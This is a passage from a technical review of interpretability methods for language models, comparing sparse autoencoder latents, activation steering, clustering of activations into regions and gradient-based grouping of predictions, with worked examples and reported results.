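If the edge of a firing set is a real boundary, the model should treat inputs on either side of it differently. To test this, researchers can move an activation along the curve in small equal steps, let the rest of the model run, and record the output. This is a form of steering, which means changing activations to change what a model does. If the output barely changes, jumps near the latent's edge (around 6 or 10 a.m. for the "morning" latent) and then settles, the edge is a real boundary. If the output changes gradually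 all the way, the edge is only where that latent's part of the curve ends.

Bhalla and colleagues ran a version of this at layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. As they moved the activation from cold to hot, the probabilities of words such as "freezing", "chilly", "warm" and "hot" changed smoothly. They saw the same for colours and days. This suggests that the edge of the "cold weather" latent is only the end of the stretch of temperatures it covers, although they didn't compare the output with the edges of particular latents.

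The path taken when steering a model from one value to another also affects its outputs. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) asked the same model questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" They fitted one curve to each answer's average activation at layer 28 and another to the model's output probabilities. Distances along the two curves rose together, with correlations from 0.89 for months to 0.999 for letters and ages. The researchers then steered between pairs of values, along the activation curve or in a straight line. The table shows how far, on average, the outputs strayed from those the model produces naturally.

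| Concept | Along the curve | In a straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Days | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

Probability moved steadily from one day to the next along the curve, but on the straight path it jumped between days that aren't neighbours, because that path cuts across the inside of the circle. A jump is therefore evidence of a boundary only if the path follows the curve.

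Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, found a related distortion with a continuous quantity, the mean of a normal distribution that the model is predicting. Steering from a mean of 300 towards 500 along the curve roughly preserved the distribution's spread, but steering along a straight path made it much wider.

A smooth result can also mislead. Letters have no values between M and N, yet steering between them at layer 28 also changed the output smoothly. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) argue in *Spokes, not a Ring* that changes to the activation this late in the network pass almost directly into the output probabilities. They therefore steered around the weekday circle at layer 2, using sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train." This time the output changed in steps, shifting little near each day and rapidly between days.

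The size of the effect varied between models. In Llama 3.1 8B, a push along the circle changed later activations 3.7 times as much at points between days as at the days themselves. The ratio was 6.7 in Mistral 7B but only 1.3 in the older GPT-2 XL. For pushes in all directions together, the ratio was 1.1 in Llama and about 1 in GPT-2 XL. Gupta and colleagues say the cause of such stable regions is still unclear.

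They have other evidence that the gaps between days are empty:

- *Time of day.* Mentioning an early or late hour moved the activation at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" moved it about as far. Steering halfway to the next day changed the hour the model predicted by about a minute, but an equally large push in a separate "late" direction changed it by about an hour.
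- *Uncertainty.* In sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", activations moved towards the centre of the circle, mostly staying in line with one of the two days.
- *Ordinary text.* In 32,799 web excerpts ending in a weekday, the activations for each day looked widely scattered. Most of the scatter came from context shifting all seven days together. Without that shift, the activations formed seven separate clusters.

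A "Monday" latent is therefore a better candidate for representing a category than the "morning" latent. But weekdays are easy to represent discretely because there are only seven. Gupta and colleagues haven't tested continuous concepts such as colour at an early layer, so the smooth results for colour and temperature still come only from later layers.

### Latents that fire on much of the text

Some latents fire too often to match any ordinary category. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied latents that fire on more than 10 percent of tokens, mainly in Gemma 2 2B. Ronge and colleagues found some that fire on over 90 percent.

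Sun and colleagues tested whether these dense latents are a training fault. They took activations from layer 25, removed every direction that the dense latents span, and trained a new SAE on what was left. It learned almost no dense latents. Removing the directions of equally many sparse latents didn't have this effect, so the activations themselves must contain signals that are on much of the time.

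Most latents that fire on more than 30 percent of tokens have a partner whose encoder and decoder directions are both nearly opposite to their own. Each pair covers the two ends of one axis, much like a single signed latent in the SAE of Zhu and colleagues. Sun and colleagues sorted the dense latents they could explain by role:

| Role | What the latent follows | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Position | distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or text | rank correlation above 0.4 in size |
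| Context-binding | which of the text's main topics is current | steering brings that topic back |
| Entropy | how uncertain the next-token prediction is | removing the direction lowers the uncertainty |
| Alphabet | the first letter of the next token | at least 90 of the 100 tokens most affected share a letter |
| Meaningful words | nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs | AUROC of about 0.8 |
| Main axis | the direction in which activations vary most | cosine above 0.75 |

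Only the "meaningful words" latents come close to tracking a kind of input. A position latent tracks a distance, and an alphabet latent that promotes words starting with R may fire on any text, because it concerns the next word.

Entropy latents correspond even less to a category of inputs. Their directions have almost no direct effect on any particular token. But when the activation is longer in those directions, the model's final rescaling step shrinks everything else, which spreads probability more evenly across tokens. When Sun and colleagues held the rescaling fixed, removing the most influential of these directions had much less effect on the model's uncertainty.

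Context-binding latents have a meaning within each text but apparently not across texts. One pair seemed to separate facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. The researchers steered towards each latent and had a language model judge which latent's examples the continuation resembled. For the pairs that responded best to steering, the judge couldn't tell in about 2 to 5 percent of cases with examples from the same text, and in 53 to 80 percent with examples from other texts. A name based on top examples from many texts would therefore mix unrelated topics.

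Top examples can also fail for a simpler reason. Ronge and colleagues report that some of their near-constant latents fire far more strongly on the marker that opens every text than on ordinary words. Steering with such a latent still often changed the output in line with an interpretation that ignored the marker.

Sun and colleagues explain fewer than half of the dense latents and suspect that some are noisy mixtures of sparse features. Even the real signals may not correspond to individual latents, because latents that are active together so often can divide the same directions between them in many ways.

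### Recovering a shape from its latents

Bhalla and colleagues argue that an accurate SAE must preserve the shapes in the activations, so the remaining problem is finding which latents together represent each shape. Engels and colleagues had already clustered SAE latents to find a plane in which Mistral 7B's weekday activations form a circle. But clustering by decoder direction can fail because latents that cover different parts of one shape may not point in similar directions.

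Bhalla and colleagues group latents by when they fire instead. Let $s_i$ be 1 if latent $i$ is on and −1 if it is off. They fit an Ising model, which physicists first used for magnets, to these values:

$$p(s) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\, s_i s_j + \sum_i h_i s_i\Big).$$

The number $h_i$ accounts for how often a latent fires, and $J_{ij}$ measures the direct link between two latents, controlling for the others. Mostly positive links suggest capture, mostly negative links suggest shattering, and a mixture suggests dilution. An algorithm then searches for groups with strong links of either sign, and the researchers check whether each group's firing strengths vary mainly in a few dimensions.

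The clock example gives an idea of how much evidence there is for grouping latents by how often they fire together. Suppose one token in 100 mentions a time, so each of the seven latents fires on about 1,667 tokens per million. Two unrelated latents this common would fire together by chance about three times per million tokens. Neighbours on the clock fire together about 238 times, so they are easy to link into a closed chain. Latents further apart never fire together, but in a million tokens this is hard to distinguish from the three times expected by chance. Without the 34-minute overlaps between neighbours, finding the group would take far more text.

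In a small test with three latents each for colours, days and temperature, Ising links and a simpler measure of firing together separated the three groups most clearly, while decoder similarity separated them less clearly. On a full SAE for Llama 3.1 8B, the method found groups for temperature, colour and political bias without labels, and a new one for the degree of measurement error in scientific text. There is also some evidence that the shapes are more stable than the latents. Individual latents matched poorly between different SAEs, but the coordinates they jointly gave to a particular shape matched well.

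These are selected successes, so they don't show how many groups the method misses or falsely identifies. Bhalla and colleagues found dilution in real SAEs. They call recovery after training a workaround because latents with mixed roles blur the links. Goodfire is developing architectures to find manifolds without labels, while other methods divide activations into regions with their own local directions.

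Strong links between latents also don't prove that the group describes something continuous. Latents for commas and full stops exclude each other because no token is both, and a smooth curve through their activations wouldn't mean that anything exists between a comma and a full stop. The weekday circle has the same problem, since it includes points between the days that ordinary text doesn't seem to produce. So a recovered shape still needs the steering test, preferably at an early layer.

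## Grouping activations into regions

The seven weekday clusters suggest a more direct way to look for categories. A clustering method groups activations that lie close together, so each group has definite members from the start. Researchers still have to decide how close activations must be to share a group, and they have to name the groups, just as they name latents.

### Elman's tree of words

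In the classic example, *Finding Structure in Time*, Elman (1990) trained a small network to predict the next word in a stream of simple sentences such as "woman smash plate". He generated 10,000 sentences of two or three words from a vocabulary of 29. Each word had its own input unit, so nothing in the input made "cat" more like "dog" than like "smash". At each step, the network's 150 hidden units received the current word and a copy of their own previous state.

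After training, Elman ran the sentences through the network again and averaged the hidden vectors for each word. He then grouped these averages by hierarchical clustering, which joins the closest items, then the closest groups, until everything is in one tree. The largest division was between verbs and nouns. The nouns divided into animate and inanimate, and the animate ones into humans and animals. The verbs divided by whether they always, sometimes or never take an object.

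Elman next replaced "man" with a new word, "zog", and ran the sentences through the network without retraining it. "Zog" took the place of "man" in the tree. The network had learned nothing about "zog", so its position must have come from the words before it.

Tony Plate pointed out to Elman a possible problem with that result. Nouns of the same kind tend to follow the same words, and the hidden units carry traces of the preceding words. Averaging over all contexts could therefore make similar words look alike even in an untrained network. Elman repeated the clustering on individual occurrences instead of averages, and no occurrence landed in another word's branch. He reports that the larger divisions also stayed the same.

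Chater and Conkey (1992), in *Finding Linguistic Structure with Recurrent Neural Networks*, repeated Elman's experiment and got a worse tree, which separated nouns and verbs poorly. Their network also predicted less accurately. They suggest that this may be because they gave each word its own input unit, but Elman had done that too. The tree improved greatly when they averaged the hidden vectors by the next word instead of the current one. The same vectors can therefore give different categories, depending on how the researcher groups them before clustering.

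They then clustered the words without the network, by how likely each word was to follow each of the others, and got a tree very similar to their network's first one. So a tree of this kind shows that the network has learned the statistics of its training text, but it is weaker evidence that the network has categories of its own.

Elman introduced the simple recurrent network in 1988. The same year, Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland trained one on strings from an artificial grammar and clustered its hidden vectors (*Learning Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks*, 1988). The clusters reflected the whole path that led to the current symbol, as far as that path mattered for prediction.

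### Recursive k-means

In 2026, a researcher tried a similar approach on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model from Alibaba. The data were nearly 25 million activations from layer 20, on text from The Pile. The researcher subtracted the average activation from each one, scaled the results to length 1, and then grouped them as follows:

1. Run k-means on a sample of 1 million activations to get 64 groups.
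2. Split each group in two with k-means, using only that group's members, and repeat until there are 64 × 2⁵ = 2,048 groups.
3. Assign every activation in the full set to the nearest of the 2,048 centroids.

Several of the first 64 groups were easy to name, such as adjectives, place names and biomedical terms. A group of nouns split into physical and abstract ones, and then into objects, spaces, concepts and social groups. Other splits made less sense, such as the first split of the verb group, which left forms of "to be" on both sides. The word "in" had several groups of its own, including one for "in" after a verb and one for "in" at the start of a sentence.

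Feature absorption can't occur in a tree like this, because each parent group consists of exactly the members of its children. If a "robin" group lies under a "bird" group, every member of the "robin" group is also in the "bird" group. But a parent group doesn't necessarily have a meaning, as the verbs show.

The researcher also tested whether the groups were coherent. In each of 500 trials, Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model, received two sets of 20 text snippets. One set contained the 20 examples closest to a single group's centroid, and the other contained one example from each of 20 different groups. The model had to pick the set that came from a single group. It was right about 97 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50 percent. When the test used the latents of an SAE with 65,536 latents instead of the groups, it was right about 79 percent of the time.

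The researcher points out a serious confound in clustering's apparent advantage. With 64 groups, each group had about 161,000 candidate examples, so the top 20 were the top 0.01 percent. With 2,048 groups, they were still the top 0.4 percent. Each SAE latent had only about 39 candidates, so the top 20 were about half of them and would have included many weak firings, which are often hard to interpret.

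The figure of 39 may be too low. It comes from dividing 2.55 million activations by the number of latents, which is right only if each activation counts towards a single latent, but an SAE normally turns on many latents per token. A higher figure would make the mismatch smaller, but still large. A fairer test would draw both sets of examples at random from all members. That would also show what ordinary members look like, which matters more for a partition because every activation is assigned to a region, including those far from any centroid.

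The researcher also replaced activations with centroids to see whether the model's output would change. One prompt ended in "import java", which the model normally continued with the name of a Java package. When the researcher replaced the last activation with one pointing towards the centroid of a group for "org" in Java imports, the model continued with a package name beginning with "org". In the other example, the centroid came from a group for full stops at the ends of sentences, and the model began a new sentence after "was". Two chosen examples can't show how often this works. The replacement also changes the activation's whole direction, so it doesn't isolate the property that gave the group its name.

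### Exemplar Partitioning

With k-means, somebody has to choose the number of groups. Exemplar Partitioning, whose detection score came up earlier, uses a distance instead. Rumbelow first takes a sample of activations and calculates a fixed centre $\mu$. Every activation $a$ then becomes

$$\phi(a) = \frac{a - \mu}{\|a - \mu\|}.$$

Subtracting the centre removes a large offset that a model's activations share, which would otherwise make any two of them look similar. Dividing by the length leaves only the direction. Rumbelow measures distance by cosine and sets the threshold at a low percentile of the distances between pairs of activations in the sample. At the first percentile, for example, about 1 percent of pairs are closer than the threshold.

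The algorithm then goes through the text once. If an activation is within the threshold of an existing exemplar, it joins the region of the nearest one. If not, it becomes the exemplar of a new region. Construction stops when a whole batch, usually 16,384 activations, creates no new regions. After that, every activation belongs to the region of its nearest exemplar, however far away that is.

Each region's exemplar stays fixed. Rumbelow avoided running averages because they shift as members are added, and some regions then drifted towards the overall average and took in most of the text. An exemplar is also a real activation from a known piece of text, so researchers can look it up. The method is a little like the exemplar theory of human categories, except that it keeps only one example per region.

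The weakness is that the exemplar is whichever activation is processed first. Suppose three bird sentences have activations at angles of 0 degrees (robin), 25 degrees (penguin) and 40 degrees (roast chicken), and the threshold is 30 degrees.

- If the robin comes first and the chicken second, they are 40 degrees apart, so each gets its own region. The penguin then joins the chicken.
- If the penguin comes first, the other two are within 30 degrees of it, and all three belong to one region.

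To find out how much this matters in practice, Rumbelow built dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B five times, with the text in a different order each time, and paired up the most similar regions. She also proposes a score, calculated from a single dictionary, for predicting which regions will reappear:

$$D_i = \log_{10}(n_i c_i^2).$$

Here $n_i$ is the number of members in region $i$, and $c_i$ is the length of their average vector, which is 1 if they all point the same way and smaller if they spread out. The average cosine between paired region means was 0.80 to 0.83 for the fifth of regions with the highest scores and about 0.6 for the fifth with the lowest. The rank correlation between a region's score and its average cosine was about 0.68, so the score is good enough for setting aside doubtful regions but can't guarantee that any particular region would reappear.

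The number of regions depends on the threshold, so it isn't a count of the model's categories. At layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, it ranged from 203 with the threshold at the tenth percentile to 20,295 with it at the first. A fixed threshold still allows comparisons between kinds of text. At layer 20, chat filled 89 regions, mathematics 54 and computer code 42.

### What the detection scores measure

Exemplar Partitioning did very well on AxBench, where the best SAE latent scored 0.911 and a trained probe scored 0.946. Rumbelow used the training texts to choose the best region for each of the 500 concepts, then tested that region on new texts.

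| Distance percentile | Regions | Mean AUROC using the region's average | Mean AUROC using its exemplar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 18,674 | 0.930 | 0.914 |
| 1 | 5,796 | 0.937 | 0.832 |
| 2 | 2,037 | 0.915 | 0.842 |
| 4 | 686 | 0.919 | 0.864 |
| 8 | 226 | 0.889 | 0.866 |

The headline figure of 0.937 comes from the best of the 10 settings, but the neighbouring settings give similar results. The dictionary with 5,796 regions needed about 3.6 million tokens, roughly a thousandth of the number used to train the SAE.

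However, the benchmark didn't test whether tokens belong to the chosen region. Each text's score was the highest cosine similarity between any of its tokens and the region's average, regardless of which region that token was in. The average therefore worked as a direction, much like a probe, and the region's boundary didn't affect the score. In the bottom row, there were 226 regions for 500 concepts, so at least one region must have served as the detector for three or more concepts, and its membership can't match all of them exactly. The scores show that clustering finds useful directions, but not that the regions are categories.

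Rumbelow's probe results do use region membership. For each text, she calculated the share of tokens that fell in each region, and trained a linear classifier on these shares to predict labels such as profession, sentiment, news topic or language. With 20,295 regions, the classifier reached 90.5 percent of the accuracy of one trained on the full activations. With 203 regions, it reached 82 percent, even though a single region label had replaced each token's 2,304 numbers.

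The percentages are slightly inflated because they include answers that guessing would get right. At 203 regions, the accuracies being compared were 0.786 and 0.959. If guessing would get half the answers right, the regions kept about 62 percent of the improvement over guessing, and the largest dictionary kept about 80 percent. The classifier can also combine thousands of regions, so its accuracy doesn't imply that any single region matches a label.

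In another experiment, a familiar category was spread over many regions. Rumbelow built dictionaries from the last token of 1,176 harmful prompts and as many benign ones. In the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, 99 and 100 percent of the harmful prompts, respectively, fell into regions with no benign members at the best layers, even though a model sometimes complied with such prompts. The share was far lower at every layer of the base versions. The purely harmful regions numbered 37 in Gemma and 91 in Llama, and combining them into a single "harmful" category required the labels.

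The harmful and benign prompts came from different datasets, so the regions might partly reflect differences in wording. Clustering the prompts by their words and word pairs put only 27 percent of the harmful ones into groups with no benign prompts, so vocabulary probably does not explain most of the separation.

### Regions with their own directions

A partition treats all members of a region alike. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, also describe where an activation lies within its region. They use a mixture of factor analysers, a statistical model that treats the data as many overlapping clouds of points. An activation from cloud $k$ has the form

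$$x = \mu_k + W_k z + \varepsilon,$$

where $\mu_k$ is the centre of the cloud, the columns of $W_k$ are the directions in which it is stretched, $z$ holds a coordinate for each direction, and $\varepsilon$ is noise. The researchers gave every region 10 local directions.

Suppose the "bird" region has its centre at (1, 0) and a local direction of (0, 1). The roast chicken's activation is (0.9, 0.5), and its reconstruction is the centre plus 0.5 along the local direction, or (1, 0.5), for a squared error of 0.01. K-means had an error of 0.26 in the same example because it could only use the centre. Budd and colleagues proved that giving each cluster private directions is the most accurate arrangement in their family of methods.

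Assignment works by probability instead of distance:

$$R_k(x) = \frac{\pi_k\, p(x \mid k)}{\sum_j \pi_j\, p(x \mid j)}.$$

Here $\pi_k$ is the share of activations that come from cloud $k$, and $p(x \mid k)$ is the density of that cloud at $x$. The shape of a cloud therefore affects its boundary. For example, two equally common clouds might lie on a line, one centred at 0 with a standard deviation of 1 and the other at 3 with a standard deviation of 0.5. A point at 1.8 is nearer to the second centre, but it has a 64 percent probability of belonging to the first cloud, because the second is so narrow. An activation can thus belong partly to two regions, although most people who use the method assign it to the more likely one.

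Training starts from k-means centroids and adjusts the centres and directions together to make the observed activations as probable as possible. Shafran and colleagues trained mixtures of about 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 regions on two layers each of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, using 100 million activations per mixture.

Some regions are narrow and others broad. One narrow region in Llama contains the word "National" in different contexts, and its local directions separate sports leagues from government bodies. One broad region covers film and fiction genres, and its local directions separate fantasy from television series and spy stories.

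As the number of regions grew, most of Gemma's became narrow, grouping activations by token. Llama's remained mostly broad even with 32,000 regions, grouping activations by topic. Shafran and colleagues suggest that architectural differences, such as in normalisation and attention design, may be partly responsible. A language model labelled the regions as broad or narrow, and it agreed perfectly with three people on a sample of 29. People agreed much less about whether a local direction reflected meaning or syntax.

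Familiar categories were again spread over several regions. One neighbourhood covered emotions, with separate regions for happiness, surprise and others. Shafran and colleagues checked the three nearest neighbours of each of 670 regions. For 61 percent of the regions, at least one neighbour had the same theme, and for 20 percent all three did. Nearness is therefore a useful clue to a shared theme, but someone still has to decide where the neighbourhood ends.

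### Comparing the mixtures with SAEs

Shafran and colleagues also compared how much of each reconstruction people can interpret. They split an activation into parts, labelled each part as interpretable or not, and weighted it by its length. The interpretable share was 0.96 for the mixtures and 0.29 for SAEs. This is a striking gap, but the comparison favours the mixtures in several ways:

- *Number of parts.* A mixture's reconstruction has two parts, the region's centre and the local offset. An SAE's has one for every active latent, and each needs a suitable description.
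- *Different tests.* An SAE latent counted as interpretable if its description on Neuronpedia related to the text. Such descriptions are often poor, so part of the shortfall may be due to them. For a local offset, people judged whether an activation's nearest neighbours in the region shared a concept that distant members lacked. No ready-made description had to fit.
- *Length.* A region's centre probably includes the large offset that all activations share, which makes it long. One good label for the centre can then account for most of the score.

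The result does support the narrower claim that giving an activation's region and its position within that region makes a description easier to read than a long list of latents. An easy description can leave a lot out, so reconstruction error also needs to be compared. The table gives the average squared error per coordinate, with about 32,000 regions for the k-means and mixture columns.

| Model and layer | SAE | K-means | Mixture |
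|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 6 | 0.592 | 1.104 | 0.800 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 18 | 4.595 | 5.966 | 4.477 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 8 | 0.023 | 0.005 | 0.004 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 22 | 0.038 | 0.066 | 0.045 |

In Shafran and colleagues' own figures, the largest mixture had lower errors than the SAE at two of the four layers, although they write that the SAEs had lower errors in every setting. At layer 8 of Llama, even k-means beat the SAE, which suggests something was wrong with that SAE or with the way it was applied. The mixtures consistently beat k-means, so the local directions capture real structure inside the regions.

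Further tests show which properties depend on the region and which on the position inside it. The RAVEL benchmark measures how well a method locates the part of an activation that holds a fact, such as a city's continent, by changing that part and checking the model's answer. On Gemma, the mixtures scored 86 percent for continents, and the regions' centres alone scored the same. On multiple-choice questions, where the target is the position of the right answer, the score was 80 percent with the local directions and 39 percent without them, so the centres missed information the model needs to answer.

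The regions weren't always necessary. A single factor analysis, with one set of directions for all activations, did as well as the mixtures on RAVEL. It scored only 35 percent on Gemma's multiple-choice questions, so the regions mattered for that task. The researchers trained the mixtures in these tests on the benchmark's own data and used only 25 to 250 regions, far fewer than in the general-purpose mixtures, so the results are weak evidence about the general-purpose regions.

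All these methods also lack a way to leave an activation unassigned. Shafran and colleagues warn that an activation unlike anything in the training text may go to the nearest region even if no region fits it. The sentence about the late bus mentions neither birds nor food, but it would still be assigned to a region, and in a small dictionary it might be grouped with the sentences about birds.

### The heaviest property decides the group

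Clustering has a more basic limit, which Rumbelow explains with colour words. Suppose there are again 10 colours, 5 languages and 4 grammatical roles, and the activation at a colour word is the sum of a colour direction with weight 3, a language direction with weight 2 and a role direction with weight 1. All the directions are perpendicular and have length 1.

Two activations that differ only in colour are a squared distance of 3² + 3² = 18 apart. A difference in language alone gives 8, and a difference in role alone gives 2. A difference in both language and role gives 10. Centring the activations and scaling them to length 1 doesn't change this order. The groups then depend on the threshold:

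| Threshold on squared distance | Groups | What the members of a group share |
|---|---|---|
| between 10 and 18 | 10 | colour |
| between 2 and 8 | 50 | colour and language |
| below 2 | 200 | colour, language and role |

No threshold produces five groups that match the five languages, or four that match the roles. Any threshold loose enough to group red French words with blue French words also groups red French words with red English words, which are closer to them. A property that always contributes less to the distance than others can only subdivide the groups set by those other properties.

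Rumbelow tested this on Gemma 2 2B with short prompts such as "40 (blue) red", using every ordered pair of different colours from red, blue and yellow. At a coarse threshold, the last token's activations formed three regions, one for each final colour. At a finer threshold, they formed six, one for each ordered pair. No region contained all the prompts with blue in brackets. In a second version, yellow appeared only in brackets. It never had its own region, but at a fine threshold the red and blue regions each split according to whether yellow was in the brackets. Even finer thresholds produced up to 29 regions, which matched neither the final colours nor the pairs.

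An SAE doesn't have this problem. If a latent's direction is perpendicular to the others, and its property is present at strength $s$, the loss is lowest when the latent fires at $s - \lambda/2$. With $\lambda$ = 0.05, a role latent would fire at 0.975 instead of 1, and only a property weaker than 0.025 would disappear. The weight of the colour makes no difference here, but it can in a TopK SAE, where a light property may not be among the K highest scores. Any SAE also needs a spare latent for the role, and training may merge the role with something else. SAEs have an advantage when activations are sums of reusable parts, as in the example with 19 latents and 200 cells, but trained SAEs don't reliably find those parts.

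Clustering handles combinations that aren't the sum of their parts, and it can also cover rare cases better than an SAE. Exemplar Partitioning gives a region to any activation that is far enough from the rest, however rare, whereas an SAE gains little from using a latent for something that rarely occurs.

A fine partition preserves the lighter properties. With 50 groups, "French" is the union of 10, and a classifier trained on labels can combine them, as Rumbelow's did. In a mixture, French may be a local direction inside the "red" region, but the "blue" region has its own directions, and nothing links the two sets. The distances to other regions also give information that membership doesn't. In the colour test with three regions, the nearest region always matched the final colour, and the second-nearest matched the colour in brackets.

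The AxBench scores fit the additive account surprisingly well. If a region contains all the red words, its members' languages and roles average out to the same values as in the whole dataset, so subtracting the centre removes them and leaves only the red direction. An exemplar keeps the language and role of one particular word, which may be why exemplars made worse detectors. So clustering can find the directions that an SAE is meant to find, but only for properties strong enough to form their own groups.

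The two methods seem to find largely different groups. Rumbelow compared the 100 tokens that scored highest for each region's direction with the 100 strongest firings of each SAE latent. At best, about one region in five had a latent that matched it with an F1 above 0.5. In the largest dictionary, only 6.7 percent of latents had a region that matched them that well. Each method may find real groups that the other doesn't, so the low overlap doesn't show which method is missing something.

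Regions are also hard to name, because people tend to name a region after the most prominent thing its members share. A region of French words for red used as grammatical subjects would probably get the name "red", and so would the region next to it, where the words are objects. Rumbelow suggests naming regions by how they differ from their neighbours, but hasn't yet tested this.

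## Grouping predictions by how the model produces them

Firing sets and regions both depend on what an activation looks like, but the rest of the network may use two similar activations differently, or use two different ones in the same calculation. A few methods therefore group next-token predictions by how the model produces them. The model's loss on a prediction is high when the model gave the correct token a low probability. These methods measure how that loss depends on the model's parameters, and group predictions for which the dependence is similar.

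Grouping predictions by how the model produces them changes which inputs belong together. A model can predict "is" in both "A robin is singing in the garden" and "The bus is late" because a singular subject has just ended, so the two predictions belong together even though only one sentence mentions a bird. The model may predict "time" after "Once upon a" because the phrase is fixed, but after "We ran out of" because of what the sentence means, so these predictions belong in separate groups although the token is the same.

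A category must also be one the model treats as a single kind, and these methods address that requirement more directly than a list of activating texts does.

### Skills as discrete units

The approach comes from a theory about why larger language models predict better. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes that a model's knowledge consists of separate skills and facts, called quanta. A model either has a quantum or lacks it, and training tends to add the most frequently useful ones first.

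Suppose the $k$-th most useful quantum helps on a share of predictions proportional to $k^{-(\alpha+1)}$, and a model has learned the first $n$. The loss that better skills could still remove is then proportional to

$$\sum_{k>n} k^{-(\alpha+1)} \approx \frac{n^{-\alpha}}{\alpha}.$$

This is a power law in $n$, like the curves researchers see when they enlarge language models. Each skill appears abruptly, but the average over thousands of skills changes smoothly.

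Michaud and colleagues built an artificial task that works this way. It has 500 subtasks, and in each one the network must determine whether three particular bits of a 100-bit string contain an odd number of 1s. Small networks learned each subtask abruptly, but their overall loss fell smoothly.

The researchers compared language models of different sizes from the Pythia family, which the research group EleutherAI trained on The Pile. The loss on some tokens dropped sharply at one model size, but on most tokens it improved at several sizes. They call a prediction monogenic if it depends on one quantum and polygenic if it depends on several, terms borrowed from genetics. If quanta exist, most token predictions are polygenic.

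### Clustering gradients

To look for quanta in a language model, Michaud and colleagues used gradients. The gradient of the loss on one prediction lists how fast that loss would change if somebody nudged each parameter. Parameters that play no part in the prediction have entries near zero. If two predictions have similar gradients, the model probably uses the same parts to make both. The researchers call this proxy crude. It works as follows:

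1. Take 10,000 tokens from The Pile to which the smallest Pythia model gave a probability above 90 percent.
2. Compute the gradient for each token. Leave out the parameters that turn tokens into vectors and back, because these may reflect which tokens are involved more than what the model does with them.
3. Scale each gradient to length 1 and compute the cosine between every pair.
4. Sort the tokens into 400 groups by spectral clustering, which treats similarities as links and looks for groups with strong links inside and weak links between them.

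The researchers also left out tokens that the model could copy from earlier in the text. These are very common, and early trials failed to group them.

Many, but not all, of the 400 groups were coherent. In one, the model continues a numerical sequence, whichever number comes next. Most groups contained predictions of only one token, but the model usually predicted it for a recognisable reason. The method also worked on a model trained on simple children's stories, where one group contained predictions of "time" after "Once upon a" and another contained predictions of the comma after opening phrases such as "One day".

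These judgements come from reading the groups, without a numerical score. The artificial task allows a stricter check because its correct groups are known. Gradients from the same subtask were more similar on average than gradients from different ones. But when the researchers plotted group size against rank on logarithmic scales, the slope was about −1.1, while the subtasks' true frequencies had a slope of −1.4. The method therefore distorts group sizes even when every input uses one skill. For the language model, the slope was −1.24 and the theory predicted −1.08. The researchers put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the near agreement only weakly supports the theory.

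### When a prediction uses two skills

Putting each prediction in exactly one group assumes that it uses only one skill, which Michaud and colleagues call "likely unrealistic". They kept only confident predictions, partly because they expected those to use only one skill more often, so the 400 groups come from unusually favourable data.

Pythia's vocabulary has a single token for a full stop followed by a closing quotation mark. To predict it, a model plausibly has to work out both that the sentence is ending and that a quotation is open. Let $a$ be the gradient direction for ending a sentence and $b$ the one for closing a quotation, both of length 1 and perpendicular. If the prediction relies equally on both skills, its gradient points along $a + b$, and

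$$\cos(a+b,\,a) = \frac{(a+b)\cdot a}{\|a+b\|} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}} \approx 0.71.$$

The cosine with $b$ is also 0.71, so the prediction is equally similar to the plain full stops and the plain closing quotation marks, but a hard clustering must put it in one group. It joins the full stops if sentence-ending accounts for slightly more of the gradient and the quotation marks if it accounts for slightly less, although the model does almost the same thing in both cases.

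| Prediction | Skills used | Cosine with $a$ | Cosine with $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full stop | ending a sentence | 1 | 0 |
| Closing quotation mark | closing a quotation | 0 | 1 |
| Both in one token | both, equally | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Both in one token | both, in the ratio 2 to 1 | 0.89 | 0.45 |

The clustering could also put the combined token in its own group. Nothing would then connect that group to the plain full stops, even though the model ends a sentence in both cases. The 200 exclusive cells for colour words have the same problem.

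Mixed predictions also weaken the groups. Two predictions that share one of their two skills have a cosine of 0.5, so a chain of such predictions can link unrelated skills.

### Susceptibilities

Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, use a different measure, called susceptibility. Instead of taking a gradient at the trained weights, they draw many slightly altered copies of the weights, favouring copies whose loss stays low. They then check which parts of the model matter for which predictions. For a component $C$, such as an attention head (one of the parts that move information between tokens), the susceptibility to token $y$ after context $x$ is

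$$\chi^C_{xy} = -\mathrm{Cov}\big[\phi_C(w),\; \ell_{xy}(w) - L(w)\big].$$

Here $\ell_{xy}(w)$ is the loss on that one prediction with weights $w$, $L(w)$ is the average loss over all text, and $\phi_C(w)$ is the rise in average loss caused by changes to $C$ alone. The covariance is positive if the two quantities tend to rise together. The susceptibility is therefore negative for predictions whose loss rises more than average when $C$ gets worse, and positive for those whose loss rises less.

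Suppose three altered copies of one head raise the average loss by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, while everything else stays fixed.

- On a closing quotation mark, they raise the loss by 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. The excess over the average is 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, so the covariance is about 0.0067 and the susceptibility is −0.0067.
- On a comma, they don't change the loss at all. The excess is −0.1, −0.2 and −0.3, and the susceptibility is +0.0067.
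- On a token whose loss rises exactly as much as the average, the susceptibility is 0.

Repeating this for every component gives a list of numbers for each prediction. This list approximates how the components would respond if that continuation appeared slightly more often in the training text.

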